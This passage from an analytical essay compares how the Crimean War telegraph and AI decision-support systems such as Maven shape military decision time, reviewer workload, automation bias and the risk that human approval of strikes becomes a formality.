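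American courts are already hearing a dispute over the developer's power. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the US government would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic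 has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The ruling concerns a risk and does not establish that Anthropic has ever steered a military decision. But no government had reason to worry about that risk with R.S. Newall and Company, because its cable could delay or lose the emperor's telegrams but could not advise him on their content.

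## Does AI leave people less time to decide than the telegraph did?

The Black Sea cable shortened the time it took to send messages. AI mostly shortens the staff work before a decision, such as collecting reports, analyzing them and drafting options. Neither directly reduces the time people spend weighing a decision once they have the information. If the deadline stays the same, both leave more time to think. People have less time only when someone uses the saved hours to act sooner or make more decisions. The US military seems to be doing this with AI-assisted targeting, although the public figures are mostly for targets and staff, not the minutes people spend on each decision.

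### What five hours each way allowed

A commander who wants a distant ruler's approval has to wait for two messages and for the ruler to decide. If T is the transmission time each way, D is the deliberation time and A is the time left before the act, approval can arrive in time only if

2T + D ≤ A

On 23 April 1855, the allied generals agreed to assault Sevastopol on the 28th, five days later. By the route used the previous autumn, a message to Napoleon III and his reply would have taken about six days each way, too long for him to answer before the assault. By cable, at the usual five hours each way, they would have taken ten hours and left him up to 110 hours to think. He did not get this chance because regular cable service began only on the 25th. For a campaign plan due to start in a month, the old route left about 18 days for thought and the cable more than 29.

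The cable was too slow to direct an assault. The attack on the Malakoff and the Redan on 18 June failed within hours, and anyone in the trenches who sent the emperor a question would have waited ten hours for the answer, even if he had replied at once.

An unrequested order needs only one transmission. The telegram that led Canrobert to recall the Kertch expedition was such an order, so it arrived in time even though it took about a day.

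Slow messages could protect a decision made on the spot, as happened in Japan in 1864. Sir Rutherford Alcock, the British envoy, organized an international naval attack on coastal batteries that had closed the Shimonoseki Straits to trade. Nicholls (2009), in *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century*, recounts that the foreign secretary, Lord Russell, learned of the plan in August, recalled Alcock to London and then warned him against military action. Letters took two to three months, so the warships reached the straits on 1 September, before Russell's orders could arrive. When Alcock's full report reached London in late November, Russell told him he had been right. With a telegraph, Russell would probably have stopped an operation he later approved, though its success no doubt made approval easier.

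### Why faster messages put people in a hurry

The formula suggests that the telegraph gave governments more time to think, but some officials felt the opposite. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* quotes the British Foreign Office's senior civil servant, who complained that the telegraph put everyone in a hurry and tempted officials to "answer off-hand points which had much better be considered". The article calls him Edmond Harrison, but Edmund Hammond held the post from 1854 to 1873, the years it gives.

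Viscount Stratford de Redcliffe, the British ambassador in Constantinople during the Crimean War, told a parliamentary committee in May 1861 that telegrams could bring premature instructions, according to its *Minutes of Evidence*. He added that a telegraphed order to act at once was likely to sound more peremptory than a written despatch, and that a diplomat of little standing might not dare to depart from it even when he should. Stratford was talking about diplomats, but his description also fits Canrobert in May 1855 fairly well.

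People hurried out of habit, however, and could resist doing so. Napoleon III waited seven days before answering the news of Pélissier's victory of 7 June. Steury (2004), reviewing David Paull Nickles's book *Under the Wire*, reports that people came to see the slow exchanges of earlier diplomacy as time for reflection that they had since lost. But Steury denies that speed was the problem in the crisis of July 1914, since Vienna took more than three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to send Serbia an ultimatum.

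Steury also describes work that the formula leaves out. Embassy staff had to encode every telegram they sent and decode every one they received, and the number of messages kept growing. The telegraph saved travel time but added to office work, as Simpson found in the Crimea, whereas AI reduces office work.

### Where AI enters a decision

Military writers often describe decisions as a cycle of four steps, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd first used to explain air combat. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* finds a use for AI in each of them:

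- Observe: collect information. AI filters drone video, satellite images and other feeds, and picks out possible threats.
- Orient: work out what the information means. Software points out connections, estimates risks and suggests what may happen next.
- Decide: choose a course of action. Simulations let a staff compare more options in less time.
- Act: carry it out. AI controls some drones and defensive weapons that can respond within milliseconds.

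A decision-support system, which gathers information and proposes or ranks options for a human to choose from, works in the first three steps. An autonomous weapon also carries out the fourth.

James Johnson's *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that admirers of Boyd's cycle overrate speed and neglect orientation, which depends on a commander's experience and shapes what the commander notices. Johnson doubted that machines could orient well. AI has improved a great deal since 2022, which weakens that doubt, but orientation still affects how much time an officer needs. An officer who receives a ranked list of targets has not sorted the evidence, and needs time to understand the situation before judging whether the list is right.

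For a modern headquarters, transmission takes seconds and preparation takes most of the time. If P is preparation time, the condition becomes

P + D ≤ A

Suppose a staff has six hours before a strike and spends five on preparation and one on deliberation. If software cuts the preparation to ten minutes, the commander could deliberate for almost six hours. The commander could also strike after an hour and ten minutes, with no more deliberation than before, or handle five targets in the time one used to take. Boyd's theory favors acting sooner, because it holds that the side that completes the decision cycle faster wins. The commander may also have to strike quickly because the target, such as a mobile missile launcher, can drive away.

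### How much can one person review?

Suppose a system makes 60 proposals an hour and each one needs five minutes of review. That is 300 minutes of work every hour, enough to fully occupy five reviewers. A single reviewer would have one minute for each proposal. Even five reviewers would sometimes fall behind, because proposals don't arrive evenly and the reviewers would have no spare time.

In its campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support software. Maven ran on Anthropic's Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site citing *The Washington Post*. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Al-Monitor (2026), which cites various media accounts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies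 (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the pace at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, so it is unclear how much the system contributed to these numbers.

Striking a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't prove that reviewers were rushed. At five minutes each, the targets would need 83 hours of review, which would take four people on duty around the clock. Planners had probably also chosen some of the first day's targets before the war. Whether reviewers were rushed depends on how long a proper check takes, and five minutes may be far too short. If checking for civilians and outdated intelligence takes three hours, the thousand targets would need 125 reviewers on duty around the clock.

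Hvylya, citing a *WIRED* excerpt from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports a much higher figure. It says US forces went from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with Maven's computer vision, and to 5,000 once Maven included large language models. The last number came from officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery for the US government. It is hard to reconcile with the count from Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign and reported 5,500 targets struck by 11 March, or about 500 a day. The 5,000 is probably the number of targets the system could propose each day rather than the number US forces hit.

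The same excerpt contains the closest thing to a published figure for how long human review takes. With Maven, one team can find and hit a target in minutes, a process that used to take hours. In the fastest cases, human approval has to fit within those minutes. It is unknown how common such cases are.

### Smaller staffs and known errors

Using Maven, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work with 20 people that had required 2,000 in 2003, according to a 2024 study by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The comparison comes from a demonstration several years ago, and a demonstration is easier than a war. But even if the hundredfold difference is greatly exaggerated, there would still be a saving in staff.

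Maven's use has since spread well beyond target lists. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data. CSET thinks similar software could speed up supplying ammunition and planning air missions, but found that the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which sits with individual units in slides and homemade spreadsheets.

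There is less evidence about errors. Al-Monitor reports that the targets struck on the first day in Iran included a school in a building that had once been part of a military complex. The mistake could have come from an outdated record, a hurried reviewer or a bad suggestion from the software, and the strike alone is not enough to determine which.

In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) describes one early use of the system in detail. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. The raid, not the software, created the time pressure, but without the software's alert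 the commander might never have faced the decision.

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that Maven had reduced it. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is still classified, so the increase cannot be attributed to AI, but it is evidence against the claim that AI had already made targeting safer.

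### When approval becomes a formality

Critics worry that people will keep approving strikes without really deciding anything. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Experts in Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* call human oversight a rubber stamp. The lawyer Davit Khachatryan, quoted by Vision of Humanity, wants "a genuine human veto at every stage". Reviewers would need enough time and information to find a reason to use that veto.

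Extra time helps little if reviewers simply trust the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over one's own evidence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) tested it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, in some versions of the task with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most.

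The participants were members of the public, not officers with lives at stake, so these effects may be larger or smaller in a headquarters. The pattern is still a concern for armies that plan to solve the problem with training, because a short course might move people from distrust to too much trust. It also matters more as the number of users grows, and more than 100,000 people now use Maven, according to a Pentagon official in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

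Cooper replies to the critics that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI cuts work that took hours or days to seconds. Faster preparation can leave more time for judgment. Benjamin Jensen, who wrote with Kwon on mission command, makes this case in a 2025 CSIS study, *Rethinking the Napoleonic Staff*. He argues that headquarters have grown with the flow of information until coordinating them became a burden, and that a large command post is an easy target. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could take over routine staff work, so that a smaller group could compare more options and decide sooner. He wants people to keep questioning and correcting the agents, and warns against officers letting the agents think for them.

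Jensen is probably right that much staff work is drudgery that software can do. Whether officers then think more depends on how many of them remain. If ten officers each spend 80% of their time preparing options and 20% judging them, together they do 120 minutes of judging an hour. If AI agents take over all the preparation and all ten officers stay, they can do 600 minutes. If the army keeps only two, the total falls back to 120, and if the agents also produce five times as many proposals, the officers have a fifth as much time for each. An army can have both a smaller staff and more time for judgment, but each officer it cuts reduces the time gained.

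The Pentagon's projects tend to favor speed, as with the tool described in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026). Daily air missions are planned more slowly, on a 72-hour schedule that CSET thinks AI could shorten. If software finished the preparation in one day, commanders could either send the aircraft two days earlier, with fresher information about the targets, or keep the old schedule and spend those two days looking for mistakes in the plan.
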